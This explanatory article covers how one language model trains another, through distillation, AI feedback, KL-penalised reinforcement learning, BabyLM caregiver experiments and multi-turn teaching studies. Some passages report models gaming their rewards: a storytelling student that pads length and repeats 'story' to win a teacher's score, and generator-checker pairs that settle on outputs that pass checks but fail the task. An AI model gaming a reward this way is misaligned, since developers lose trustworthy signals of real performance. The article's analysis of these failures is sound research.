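# Using one language model to teach another: simulated caregivers, teacher-student training and self-play

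## Teacher, student and the ways one model can train another

Developers first trained large language models, which are programs that continue text, on text that people had written and later also on people's judgements of the models' answers. Other language models now do much of this writing and judging. One model, called the teacher, writes example answers, grades attempts, takes part in a practice conversation or makes up exercises, and another, called the student or learner, changes as a result. The teacher is usually larger and stronger, though some methods use a copy of the student as the teacher. The idea also has roots in the study of child language. *Towards Interactive Language Modeling* (ter Hoeve, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2021) models its teacher on a caregiver and its student on a child.

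### The stages of training

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. Given some text, it outputs a probability for each token in its vocabulary being the next one. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next. It does this by reducing the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. The loss is about 0.7 if the model gave the correct token a probability of 50%, and about 4.6 if it gave it 1%.

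Pretraining applies this procedure to an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. The resulting "base" model continues documents and has no particular tendency to answer questions. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages of training, the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B completes "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush's name and then runs on into unrelated fragments of web pages. Tülu 3 405B, which has gone through the later stages, gives the name and the dates of Bush's two terms, then stops.

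Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is usually the first of those later stages. It keeps the next-token loss but trains the model on prompts paired with good responses, so the model learns to reproduce those responses token by token. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, something scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less so. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes fine-tuning as imitating given answers and reinforcement learning as updating a model from its own output.

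For a sum or a piece of code, a program can supply the score. For most requests there is no such program, and developers train a reward model, a language model that they have altered to output a single number for a response. Its training data are comparisons: a prompt, two responses, and a record of which one a judge preferred. The standard method assumes that the chance of preferring response A to response B depends only on the gap between their scores:

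P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

A gap of one point means the judge should prefer A about 73% of the time, and a gap of two points about 88%. The reward model is fitted to the judges' choices, not to whether the answers are true, so if judges tended to choose long or flattering answers, it will score such answers higher.

Lambert calls the recipe OpenAI used for InstructGPT in 2022 the classic case. It took roughly 10,000 examples for fine-tuning, comparisons on 33,000 prompts for the reward model, and another 31,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a shortcut that uses the same kind of comparisons to directly raise the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. It avoids two drawbacks that *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, lists for the longer route: training a reward model and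 repeatedly generating answers.

### Five channels from teacher to student

Training can involve a teacher model at any of these stages. For example, a student model learning arithmetic might get the question "What is 17 × 6?"

The simplest way for one model to teach another is through example text. The teacher writes out a solution that ends in 102, and the developer uses it for supervised fine-tuning of the student. The text gives the student one token for each position and no information about what else the teacher might have written. The developer needs only this text, so the teacher can be a commercial model that returns nothing else.

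Token probabilities carry more information than the teacher's text alone. The teacher might assign 94% to 102, 4% to 112 and the rest to other tokens. A student trained to match those figures receives the teacher's whole ranking of alternatives at every position, including its likely mistakes. Developers call both training on text and training on probabilities distillation. Matching probabilities often requires the teacher and student to split text into the same tokens.

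With scores or preferences, the student writes the responses, and the teacher either scores them or picks the better of two. Researchers call this AI feedback when a model replaces a human rater. The student receives very little information, sometimes a single bit for a whole page of reasoning, and learns how good its response was but not how to write a better one. A developer can use the scores to weight the updates in reinforcement learning, or to filter the responses and fine-tune on those that pass. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (Li, Sun and Deng, 2026) argues that such a coarse signal has an advantage, because a verdict of "correct" treats all correct solutions alike and so does not tie the student to one wording or one subject.

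In a conversation, the teacher's text depends on what the student has just produced. If the student answers 112 because it made a mistake in carrying, the teacher can point to the wrong digit. This correction becomes part of the text the student uses to predict its next words, so it can change the next answer without changing any weights. For the effect to last beyond the conversation, the developer has to train the student on the transcript or on a score for it.

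Finally, the teacher can set tasks without supplying the answers, such as "What is 17 × 16?" The teacher chooses what the student practises and how hard the practice is, but something else must check the student's answers. This becomes a serious issue in self-play, where copies of one model both set the problems and solve them.

These channels combine freely. In on-policy distillation, for instance, the student writes the text and the teacher supplies probabilities for each token of it.

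### Why developers use models as teachers

Cost is the first consideration in choosing between human and model judgements. By Lambert's figures for 2026, a human preference judgement costs about a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars, while one from a strong model costs less than a cent. A million comparisons would therefore cost about a million dollars or more from people and under ten thousand dollars from a model.

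Because model-written data costs less than human-written data, developers can make much more of it. Alpaca, an early fine-tuning dataset of model-written answers from 2023, has about 10 million tokens. OpenThoughts 3, a set of model-written reasoning from 2025, has on the order of 10 billion. Human experts could hardly write that much, and hiring them is slow. Lambert describes contracts that developers must schedule weeks ahead and that deliver data in weekly batches. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) adds that human feedback may no longer be informative enough to improve a model that already matches its supervisors in ability.

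A model is also a repeatable teacher, because its weights stay the same until somebody changes them. A researcher can use the same teacher with a thousand students, then change one instruction and run it again. This is harder with human raters, who get tired, disagree with one another and quit.

However, a model that judges consistently can also repeat the same mistake. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data are "high-noise and low-bias" and model-made preference data "low-noise and high-bias". A tired person may wrongly mark 112 as correct once in a hundred times, and the other ninety-nine judgements outvote the mistake, but a model with a faulty representation of multiplication may mark it as correct every time.

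### What a reward does to the student

We can calculate exactly how much damage such a judge does for an idealised student, but we need a way to measure how far training has moved a model.

A model's policy is the probability it gives to each possible response to a prompt. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one such distribution, P, is from another, Q. For each response, take the ratio of its probability under P to its probability under Q. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over responses drawn from P.

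KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) · log( P(y) / Q(y) ), summed over all responses y

The result is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It also depends on their order. If P splits its probability evenly between two answers and Q splits it 90 to 10, then KL(P ‖ Q) is about 0.51 and KL(Q ‖ P) is about 0.37.

In reinforcement learning the reward is usually an imperfect stand-in for what the developer wants, and a student that chases it without limit ends up with responses that score well and are bad. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for straying from the starting point. The student is to maximise

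average reward − β · KL(new ‖ old)

where "old" is the policy before training and β sets the strength of the penalty. The policy that does this best is

best(y) = old(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) / Z

The formula multiplies each response's old probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward r. It then divides by Z, the average of that factor under the old policy, so that the new probabilities add up to one.

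The proof begins by solving the formula for the reward, which gives r(y) = β log( best(y)/old(y) ) + β log Z. Substituting this for r turns the quantity to maximise into β log Z − β · KL(new ‖ best). Only the second term depends on the new policy, and it is zero exactly when new and best are the same. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, derives the result from a more general identity and traces the formula back through control theory to the Boltzmann distribution of physics. DPO uses the same rearrangement. The term β log Z cancels when comparing two responses to the same prompt, so a developer can compute the difference in their rewards from probabilities alone.

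Suppose that the arithmetic student gives the correct answer, 102, in 70% of its attempts and a wrong answer, 112, in the other 30%. A faulty judge gives 112 a reward of 1 and 102 a reward of 0, and β is 1. The factor for 112 is e, about 2.72, and the factor for 102 is 1, so Z is 0.7 + 0.3 × 2.72, or about 1.52. The probability of 112 rises from 30% to 0.82 divided by 1.52, or 54%. If a calculator had set the rewards, the same formula would have raised the probability of 102 from 70% to 86%.

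A response gains probability when its factor is above the average factor Z and loses probability when it is below. Whether the response is true matters only through its effect on the reward. A response that starts with zero probability stays at zero, however high its reward would be, so the scoring channel can only redistribute probability among responses the student can already produce.

Real training only approximates this. It stops before reaching the best policy, and because the model uses the same weights for every prompt, an update for one question also changes its answers to others.

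### Open and closed loops

In an open loop, the teacher and the data are fixed before training begins, so the student cannot change them. A simple example is fine-tuning on a finished file of solutions written by the teacher. If some of the solutions are wrong, the student may learn the errors, but its own mistakes do not add new errors to the file.

In a closed loop, the student's behaviour changes the teacher, the judge or the data that train it next. In the caregiver-style experiments of ter Hoeve and colleagues, the student takes an exam after each lesson, and the teacher uses the score to adjust its choice of sentences for later lessons. Yang and colleagues envisage a much larger loop, in which a model gathers its own data, selects from them, trains on them and evaluates the outcome without continuous human supervision.

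A closed loop can compound errors because each round starts from the result of the last. Suppose the developer repeats the training with the faulty judge, each time treating the latest student as the "old" policy. Even if the judge stays equally wrong, the share of 112 rises from 30% to 54%, then to 76%, then to 90%. If the developer also retrains the judge on the student's recent answers, a student that writes 112 more often can lead to a judge that scores 112 higher still. Random mistakes would largely cancel over many updates, as Li and colleagues point out, but a consistent bias adds up.

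Their paper also makes a more general argument from the data processing inequality, a theorem that no computation on a set of data can increase the information the data carry about their source. If a student trains only on material it generated itself, with no outside signal, each new version is a computation on the last, so its information about the task can stay level or fall but not rise. An outside signal raises this limit by however much information about the task it adds to what the student already contains. Test scores can still improve without new information. A student that gets 102 in 70% of its attempts already contains the right answer in a sense, and training can make it give that answer more reliably.

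So a closed loop doesn't always fail, but what comes in from outside matters. Researchers distinguish two kinds of reward. A grounded reward depends on a check outside the models, such as running a program, verifying a proof or comparing with a known answer. An intrinsic reward comes from the student's own output. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) divides intrinsic rewards into those that measure agreement among several answers and those that measure the model's certainty. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that neither type is tied to a correct answer, a result in the world or a human-grounded evaluator.

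For the arithmetic student, rewarding the most common answer would favour 102, just as the calculator does. If the student had initially given the wrong answer, 112, in 70% of its attempts, the same rule would have raised that share to 86%. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) makes the general point that majority voting on a single prompt converges on the model's most frequent answer, which may be wrong.

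A separate judge model falls between the calculator and the vote. Li and colleagues count a frozen judge or a fixed set of written criteria as an outside signal, provided that it carries information about the task and does not change along with the student. *Survival is the Only Reward* (2026) argues that a generator and a checker model tend to settle on outputs that pass the check but fail at the real task. Which description fits depends largely on whether the judge's mistakes are independent of the student's, and two models trained on much the same text may well make the same mistakes. Calculators, compilers and proof checkers avoid this problem, but they cover only arithmetic, code and formal mathematics. For an essay, a piece of advice or a turn in a conversation, the outside check has to come from people, or from a model whose judgement people have tested.

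## Small models trained by a simulated caregiver

Children learn to talk among people who answer them, while a language model in pretraining learns only from text. Some researchers suspect that this difference helps explain why children need so much less language than models do. The organisers of BabyLM, a yearly competition to train models on limited text, estimate that the language model Chinchilla was trained on well over 10,000 words for every word a 13-year-old has heard.

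Experiments with a simulated teacher go back at least to 2017, when Haichao Zhang, Haonan Yu and Wei Xu published *Listen, Interact and Talk*. Their teacher talked to a learner about nearby objects and responded to its answers with sentences and rewards. In 2021, ter Hoeve and colleagues used a simulated caregiver that chose which sentences the student would read but never replied to what the student wrote. The same year, Mitja Nikolaus and Abdellah Fourtassi rewarded a student for its own sentences and found that this was harmful if it began at the very start of training.

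### Trials and demonstrations

Ma, Wang and Chai (2024), in *Babysit A Language Model From Scratch*, successfully used interaction to train a student that starts from random weights. The student and teacher use the same design as GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019. The teacher has already had 100,000 steps (weight updates) of ordinary next-token training on the corpus that the student will be trained on.

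An interactive step begins with the first five tokens of a real sentence. The student writes a continuation, called the trial, and the teacher writes its own continuation of the same tokens, called the demonstration. A reward model scores both texts, and the student learns from both by reinforcement learning. Three steps of plain next-token training follow each interactive step and stand in for the language a child hears passively.

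The reward has to suit a learner that improves enormously during training, so Ma and colleagues treat the number of steps as the student's age and reward it for being ahead of its age. They saved more than 100 snapshots of the teacher from its own training and had each one continue 25,000 sentence openings. They then fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, a much larger model from Meta, to estimate from a text how many steps the model that wrote it had taken. If the estimate is n̂ and the student is at step n, then

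reward = log(n̂ / n)

A student at step 500 that writes text typical of step 5,000 gets a reward of about 2.3, the natural logarithm of 10. A student that still writes at that level at step 50,000 gets −2.3. The method omits the usual KL penalty, which would have kept the student close to an earlier, worse version of itself.

The researchers measured word learning by surprisal, which is essentially the student's loss on a word where it actually occurs. A word counts as half-acquired once its surprisal has fallen halfway from its highest value to its lowest. The table shows when this happened for common words, averaged over five runs on a BabyLM corpus of under 100 million words.

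| Training | Half-acquisition (log10 of steps) | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Plain next-token training | 2.94 | about 870 |
| With trials only | 2.90 | about 790 |
| With demonstrations only | 2.60 | about 400 |
| With both | 2.10 | about 125 |

With both components, the student reached the halfway mark in about a seventh of the steps. Trials alone hardly helped, perhaps because a beginner's attempts are all too poor to contain much worth reinforcing.

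The advantage of adding trials to demonstrations shrinks when averaged over stricter thresholds, from half-acquired to 95% acquired. By that measure, the student with both learned words at about 890 steps, against 1,500 for the student with demonstrations alone. By the end of training, the two students knew about equally many words and scored about the same on a set of language-understanding tasks, at 67.5 and 67.2. On BookCorpus, a collection of books, the student with demonstrations alone learned the words of early childhood sooner by the averaged measure, at about 930 steps against 1,290 for the student with both.

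The halfway mark may be too lenient. The learning curves level off for a while at the surprisal a word would have if the student knew only its frequency, so part of the early gain could come from learning how common words are rather than how to use them.

Counting steps also makes interactive training look more efficient than it is. A 10,000-step run with interaction took two graphics processors 36 hours, while the teacher's 100,000 steps without interaction took four of the same processors 20 hours. An average step in the interactive run therefore used about nine times as much processor time, which more than cancels a sevenfold saving in steps. This calculation excludes the compute used to train the teacher and the reward model.

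Two side experiments help show what the student gained from. In one, Ma and colleagues kept the trials and demonstrations but used them as ordinary training text, without rewards. The student learned almost exactly as fast as with plain training. In the other, they replaced the teacher's demonstrations with the real sentences from the corpus and saw no noticeable difference. So the teacher's wording added nothing that the corpus lacked, which makes sense because the teacher had learned from that corpus. The student gained from the reward, which came from a model that had read far more text than the student ever would and had a record of how a successful learner develops.

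When the researchers barred the teacher from using 40 words in its demonstrations, the student learned those words more slowly, though it eventually picked them up from the corpus and its own attempts. The student's command of verbs, other predicates and function words such as "back" also tended to improve as it used them more often in trials. Ma and colleagues call this "practice makes perfect", but it is a correlation, and a student naturally uses a word more often as it learns it.

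### The BabyLM interaction track

In 2025 the BabyLM competition added an Interaction track for this kind of teaching, which let a larger model take part in the training. In the competition's standard Strict track, entrants train the best model they can on at most 100 million words, and the Strict-Small track allows only 10 million. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports the Interaction track's rules and results.

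The student could receive at most 100 million words from a corpus and the teacher combined, and could write at most 100 million of its own. It could reread text, up to a total of a billion words. The teacher had to be one of a few Llama models with up to 8 billion parameters, or any model with fewer than a billion. It could correct, score or converse with the student, but could not give the student access to its weights, internal states or token probabilities.

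As a baseline, the organisers built a system in which one model corrects another's writing. The student, again a GPT-2, read 256 tokens of a text from the corpus and continued it. Llama 3.1 8B then revised the continuation to make it more grammatical, coherent and relevant. The student trained first on the corrected text, then on the comparison between the two versions using SimPO, a relative of DPO. This process ran for 20 rounds on successive portions of the corpus.

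Four teams entered ten models. The winner scored 37.6 overall, against 37.3 for the correction baseline. In the Strict track, the organisers' best baseline scored 43.5 after training on text alone, but it used GPT-BERT, an architecture designed for small amounts of data, so the gap overstates the weakness of interaction. A plain GPT-2 trained on the same text is a closer match for the interactive students, and it scored 36.2. Charpentier and colleagues still concluded that interaction was not yet as effective as pretraining on natural text, though they expected it to remain of interest.

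The track lasted one year. In their call for papers, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, Gul, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) folded it into the two text tracks, where entrants may now use a teacher. They explained that too few teams had entered and that no interactive submission had beaten the models in the Strict track.

The new rules count every word the teacher writes towards the student's limit, and they let the teacher give at most 100 million scores, or 10 million in Strict-Small. A team that wants to use the teacher's probabilities must also count all the words the teacher was trained on. This accounts for the data behind the teacher's output, but the organisers apply the rule only to probabilities. A correction from Llama 3.1 8B therefore counts as a few dozen words, even though the model was trained on trillions.

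On 8 September 2026, the highest public score in Strict-Small was 42.25, which cannot be compared with the previous year's scores because it is based on a new set of nine measures. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the model, which an autonomous AI research system at Zhejiang University developed. Its training data included passages paired with shorter restatements. Late in training, the model was penalised for departing from the predictions of its own earlier version, to limit forgetting. The earlier version was therefore a kind of teacher, but it did not converse with the model as a simulated caregiver would.

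### Learning to tell stories

In *Once Upon a Time*, the winning entry of 2025, Mayer Martins, Bashir and colleagues (2025) had a teacher grade whole stories. They suspected that predicting the next word is too fine-grained a task to teach a model to write a coherent story.

Their student, a GPT-2, first read 90 million words ten times over. It then wrote 331,200 continuations of one fixed opening, which ended "Once upon a time, in a faraway land". For each story, Llama 3.1 8B gave a score from 0 to 3 for readability, for narrative coherence and for creativity. Its instructions described what each score meant and also told it to be nice. The reward combined the three scores, s₁ to s₃, with a bonus for the length L in words:

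reward = [ (s₁ + s₂ + s₃)/9 + 0.4 · L/100 ] / 1.4

Training also applied the usual KL penalty. Before the penalty, a 76-word story with scores of 2, 3 and 3 earns 0.85, while a 25-word story with scores of zero still earns 0.07. Under this formula, 28 extra words add as much to the reward as one extra point from the teacher.

Mayer Martins and colleagues started the storytelling training from six stages of pretraining to see how much text a student needs before such teaching is useful. The student pretrained on only 20 million words learned to earn the length bonus by writing longer stories, but the teacher's scores for them stayed close to zero. Students pretrained on 90 or 200 million words improved most. The one pretrained on 900 million ended with the highest scores and the shortest stories, so it seems to have relied least on length.

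After the storytelling, the student that had read 90 million words had an average score of 2.3, higher than that of a student that had read 500 million words and told no stories. A million words of interaction thus raised the score at least as much as 410 million more words of reading. The million apparently counts only the teacher's scores, since three scores for each of 331,200 stories make 993,600. The student also wrote about 20 million words, and the interaction took 20 hours of processor time, compared with less than 10 for reading all 900 million words.

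The students were also evaluated by the teacher's own score, which they had been trained to raise. Mayer Martins and colleagues say that the scores still need checking against human judgements. The average score is low, at 2.3 out of 9, and most of the sample stories make little sense. The samples also give reason to doubt the scores, since the highest-scoring text by the student that had read the most has almost no plot, but repeats the word "story" and includes a claim to be a great one.

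Better evidence comes from entity tracking, a test that the teacher did not grade. The model reads about objects being moved between boxes and must pick the contents of one box from five options. The student trained on the most text went from 30.3% to 33.1% after the storytelling. The improvement is plausible, because telling a coherent story involves keeping track of characters and objects. But it comes from a single training run, and a GPT-2 trained on the whole corpus without the storytelling got 31.5%. Grammar scores did not change, and scores on tasks that involved further fine-tuning fell by 0.7 points.

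The interaction with the teacher added about 0.3 points to the student's winning score, mainly from entity tracking. The student's final score was 37.6, and averaging the paper's results for it from just before the storytelling in the same way gives about 37.3. The rest of its lead over the organisers' plain GPT-2 was there before the teacher graded any stories, and probably came from different training settings.

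### Which responses from parents help grammar

Parents respond to children quite differently from a Llama model with a marking scheme. They rarely correct a toddler's grammar outright, but they do say "what?", repeat things, change the subject or exclaim with delight. In *Which Forms of Caregiver Feedback Support Grammar Learning?*, Liu, Schweitzer and Fourtassi (2026) asked whether such reactions contain enough information to improve a learner's grammar.

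They built their simulated caregivers from CHILDES, a large collection of transcribed conversations with children. For each thing a child had said, they automatically labelled how the adult responded. They then trained a separate reward model for each kind of response, which reads a child's sentence and predicts the reaction it would get:

- **Structural alignment** is the reuse of the child's sentence pattern with other words, as when a child says "I eat" and the parent replies "Mommy eats too". The researchers measured it by the overlap in pairs of neighbouring word classes.
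- **Communicative feedback** shows whether the parent has understood. An "okay" counts in a sentence's favour and a "huh?" counts against it.
- **Semantic contingency** is staying on the child's topic, measured by how similar the two sentences are in meaning.
- **Affective feedback** is warmth, approval or praise, as judged by an emotion classifier.

The students were small two-layer versions of GPT-2, pretrained on 100,000, 1 million or 10 million words of adults' speech to children. Each was then trained by reinforcement learning on one of the rewards. Liu and colleagues had the students generate text freely and used an automatic classifier to judge whether the sentences were grammatical, with up to 10,000 sentences per run. To separate the effects from chance, they repeated the experiment with three random seeds each for pretraining, reinforcement learning and sampling. The results for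 100,000 words were too noisy to be of much use. The table shows the estimated change, in percentage points, in the chance that a sentence is grammatical for students pretrained on 1 million and 10 million words.

| Reward | After 1M words | After 10M words |
|---|---|---|
| Structural alignment | +7.7 | +6.0 |
| Clarification requests | +5.0 | +3.1 |
| Acknowledgements | +1.7 (not significant) | +1.7 (not significant) |
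| Affective feedback | −3.8 | −3.1 |
| Semantic contingency | −9.2 | −6.1 |

Liu and colleagues attribute the success of structural alignment to adults' grammatical speech. Adults are more likely to reuse a child's sentence pattern when it is well formed, so a learner that repeats the patterns they reuse will gradually become more grammatical, even if nobody sets out to teach it grammar.

Staying on topic may have failed because of how parents respond to mistakes. If a child says "he a lion", a parent may well answer "yes, he's a lion", which means almost the same thing. The reward model then learns to predict a close match after an error, so the student is rewarded for making errors. Praise led to longer sentences, which leave more room for mistakes, but grammaticality fell even after the researchers controlled for length. They suggest that these kinds of feedback may support other things,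 such as vocabulary or how much a child vocalises.

None of the natural rewards improved results on minimal pairs, which are pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "the keys are on the table" and "the keys is on the table". A model passes if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability. As a control, Liu and colleagues used an ideal reward that targets grammatical errors directly, and this raised the scores. But they had trained that reward on the benchmarks' own sentence pairs, so the control shows only that reinforcement learning can raise the scores, not that feedback a child might receive would do so.

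The students therefore produced better sentences without showing that they had learned more grammar. They may have kept to simple sentences. Samples taken after training on structural alignment included "he is a turtle", "i am a monkey" and "so that is a duck". These are correct, but a student can raise its average score by producing more sentences like these and avoiding harder ones. The benchmarks may also have missed an improvement, because they test classic points of grammar that overlap only partly with the mistakes children make when they talk. Liu and colleagues propose a test built around those mistakes, which could help decide between the two explanations.

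### Practising conversation

In all these experiments, an exchange ends after one turn. The student produces an utterance and receives a score or correction, and the next exchange starts afresh. In conversation with a real caregiver, each reply has to fit the one before it.

ContingentChat, by Suchir Salhan and colleagues (2025), tries to teach this to a student trained on 100 million words. According to Charpentier and colleagues, the method trains the student further after pretraining, using a teacher model and a corpus of telephone conversations, and makes its replies more grammatical and more cohesive. Adapting the teacher's way of speaking to the student brought little further improvement. Students trained on the BabyLM corpus also sometimes produced hate speech, which made it hard to keep a conversation with the teacher going. Later analysis traced the hate speech to the corpus, which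 contained racist and sexualised text despite its child-friendly purpose, and Gul and colleagues released a cleaned version for 2026.

In *Dialogue is not enough to make a communicative BabyLM*, Francesca Padovani and colleagues (2025) tested how well a model learns from dialogue alone. Their model was good at telling which reply belonged to a conversation, but did worse than others on most of the standard tests. Adding reinforcement learning had mixed effects and sometimes hurt performance. Their best entry in the Interaction track scored 28.5, about nine points behind the winner. A transcript of other people's conversations contains no response to anything the model itself has said.

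Larger models can supply the responses, but their imitation of parents is only partly convincing. *Benchmarking LLMs for Mimicking Child-Caregiver Language in Interaction* (2024), by Jing Liu and Abdellah Fourtassi, compared Llama 3 and GPT-4o with real caregivers. The models came close in word choice and the form of single utterances, but over a conversation they echoed the child too much and varied their replies too little. Newer models may do better, but excessive echoing would be a serious flaw in a simulated caregiver. Structural alignment is informative because parents reuse only some of a child's patterns, and a teacher that echoes everything would reward errors along with correct sentences. The reward models fitted to CHILDES avoid this by learning from real parents' responses.

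### From models to children

Ma and colleagues warn against applying their findings to children, who receive far fewer demonstrations and much noisier feedback. Researchers also disagree about whether corrections play a significant part in learning a first language.

The main advantage of a simulated caregiver is that researchers can give each student model a single kind of feedback and keep everything else the same. A real child gets praise, questions and echoes all at once, and nobody could ethically withhold one of them for years. If a model's grammar improves, the feedback must contain usable information about grammar. The structural alignment result is a good example of such a finding about parents' speech. This kind of result doesn't show that children use the information, but it gives developmental psychologists something specific to look for. Earlier studies of recorded conversations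 had found that children whose parents reused their sentence patterns more often later made more progress in grammar.

To support stronger conclusions, the model would have to learn somewhat like a child. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, doubt that current models do. They reviewed models trained without a teacher on amounts of text that a child might hear. The best got 81% of minimal pairs right after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million, while individual people score around 90%. On the rarer constructions central to debates about whether grammar is partly innate, a GPT-2 trained on 10 million words scored 65%, where chance is 50%. Children reach roughly adult competence by the age of five, after hearing perhaps 50 million words. They hear those words only once, whereas these models typically go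 through their training text up to ten times.

Bazin and colleagues are most troubled that the kind of training text hardly seems to matter. A GPT-2 trained on 4.3 million words of conversation with children did no better or worse on one standard test than a GPT-2 trained on the same amount of Wikipedia. Other comparisons gave mixed results. They argue that if the models learned as children do, more childlike training material should have a clear effect.

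Other work suggests that the choice of test may hide an effect. *Child-directed speech facilitates production, not comprehension, in BabyLMs*, by Bastian Bunzeck and Sina Zarrieß (2026), found that such speech makes a clearer difference to what models write than to their scores on minimal pairs. The caregiver rewards of Liu and colleagues followed the same pattern. *Baby Scale* (2026) trained models on transcripts of the language that individual children aged six months to three years had heard. Apart from the quantity of language, a combination of its statistical features and features of the interaction best predicted a model's performance. These features were much like those that make for good input to children. Words that the models predicted better also tended to be words that children learned, although both could simply reflect how often the words come up.

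These results concern the speech around a child. A simulated caregiver adds the assumption that somebody responds to what the learner says. The storytelling student, for example, got a grade for each of its 331,200 stories. Children vary enormously in how much response they get. Alejandrina Cristia and colleagues (2019) found that people rarely speak directly to young children among the Tsimane, a forager-farmer people in Bolivia. Tsimane children still learn to speak. Responsive caregivers may well speed up learning, as they did for some of the models, but a theory in which children need constant feedback would be hard to reconcile with the Tsimane evidence.

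## Two models in conversation: teaching, correction and drift

The caregiver experiments changed the student's weights. A model can also learn from what its partner writes while its weights stay fixed. This in-context learning lasts only as long as the conversation.

### Teaching a model about ten invented species

In *Teaching LLMs Naturally*, Patania, Annese and colleagues tested how much a model can learn this way, using a subject that could not have been in any model's pretraining data. They had GPT-4o invent ten alien species, each with a diet, habitat, body form, way of moving and social structure, for a total of 50 facts. One copy of GPT-4o received the full list and taught it to another copy over 40 messages. The learner summarised what it had understood after each of the teacher's messages, and at the end it had to write out the whole list.

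The researchers compared ten teaching strategies. A top-down teacher explained the general categories and then gave examples, while a bottom-up teacher started with examples and left the learner to work out the categories. In other strategies, one side asked the questions, or explanation alternated with questions. As a control, a learner read a glossary with no conversation.

They also had the learners play 20 questions, asking yes/no questions to identify one of eight species. For comparison, a player that was given the full list of species needed a median of five questions.

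| Teaching strategy | Facts recalled, out of 50 | 20 questions, compared with the informed player |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation with learner's questions | 50.0 | No significant difference |
| Top-down explanation | 49.4 | No significant difference |
| Bottom-up with teacher's questions | 42.0 | Worse |
| Bottom-up with learner's questions | 40.0 | Worse |
| Top-down with learner's questions | 40.0 | No significant difference |
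| Explanation with teacher's questions | 29.4 | Worse |
| Top-down with teacher's questions | 25.4 | No significant difference |
| Learner's questions only | 22.6 | No significant difference |
| Glossary, no conversation | 19.0 | Not reported |
| Teacher's questions only | 16.2 | No significant difference |
| Bottom-up examples only | 0.2 | Worse |

Patania and colleagues write that every form of conversation beat the glossary. But if the column they label "expert_with_text" is the glossary, their figures show that two strategies did not beat it. The glossary's score is also suspiciously low for a short text that contained all the facts. The learner listed all ten species but matched only two of the five feature names, so it may have lost points for using different names for the features.

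The amount of information that came up in a conversation correlated strongly with recall (r = 0.89). This suggests that learners remembered more because they were given more information, a simpler explanation than the benefits of social interaction, which the researchers emphasise. Top-down explanation, which is close to a lecture, worked because the teacher stated nearly everything. When a teacher only asks questions about an invented planet, the learner has to guess the answers.

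The table also covers only one conversation per strategy. When the researchers tried four of the strategies on three sets of species, top-down explanation averaged 46.5 facts and explanation with questions from the learner averaged 39.9. Bottom-up teaching, which had scored 0.2, averaged 20.9 with a standard deviation of 25.8, so its result depends heavily on the particular run.

Recall did not correlate with success at 20 questions (r = −0.04). A learner that recalled fewer than half the facts could do about as well as the informed player. Patania and colleagues compare this to the difference between knowing facts and knowing how to use them. The game may also be too easy to show much, since three well-chosen yes/no questions can in principle single out one of eight species.

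### Corrections and second attempts

The learner could get facts about the aliens only from its teacher, but it might get a maths problem right on the second try without help. An experiment that lets a student retry until it succeeds will therefore show improvement even if the teacher's comments are useless.

Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, measured this effect separately. They tested thirteen open-weight models, with 1 billion to 120 billion parameters, in all 169 pairings of student and teacher. The student had up to ten attempts at each problem, and a program checked each answer. After a wrong answer, the teacher read the attempt and pointed out the most important mistake. The teacher was told not to reveal the answer, and in the main experiment it did not have the answer.

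The tasks were olympiad mathematics (Omni-MATH), competitive programming (Codeforces), language puzzles (Linguini) and puzzles about patterns in coloured grids (ARC-AGI-1). In the retry condition, the student was only told to revise its solution. In the self-feedback condition, a copy of the student acted as teacher. The table shows the average percentage of problems solved within ten attempts, with the gain over the first attempt in brackets.

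| Condition | Omni-MATH | Codeforces | Linguini | ARC-AGI-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrying alone | 43.9 (+20.7) | 52.8 (+17.8) | 12.0 (+7.6) | 18.2 (+11.6) |
| Self-feedback | 48.6 (+24.7) | 57.0 (+23.8) | 12.6 (+9.1) | 26.9 (+17.1) |
| Best teacher for each student | 60.5 (+36.9) | 68.7 (+35.1) | 21.6 (+17.6) | 33.2 (+23.1) |

On Omni-MATH, students gained 36.9 points with their best teacher, but retrying alone produced more than half of that gain. The teacher's comments added about 16 points. Without the retry-only baseline, the whole gain would have looked like the teacher's effect. Even the 16-point estimate is slightly too high, because the researchers picked each student's best teacher after seeing the results.

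The students solved only 43.9% of problems within ten attempts. With an independent 23% chance on every attempt, they would have solved 93%. They fell short because some problems were beyond them and they tended to repeat their mistakes. Retrying also uses some outside information, since the checking program stops the student as soon as it is right. Without the checker, a student might revise a correct answer into a wrong one.

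The averages for self-feedback don't show how much the results differ between models. Qwen3.5-9B solved 34.4% of the Omni-MATH problems by retrying and 62.9% with its own feedback, but GPT-OSS-120B fell from 67.8% to 61.5%. Llama 8B solved 24.6% by retrying, 20.7% with its own feedback, and 51.8% with feedback from a much stronger teacher, Gemma 4 26B. A copy of a weak model has the same gaps in its knowledge as the original, so it often can't find the original's mistake.

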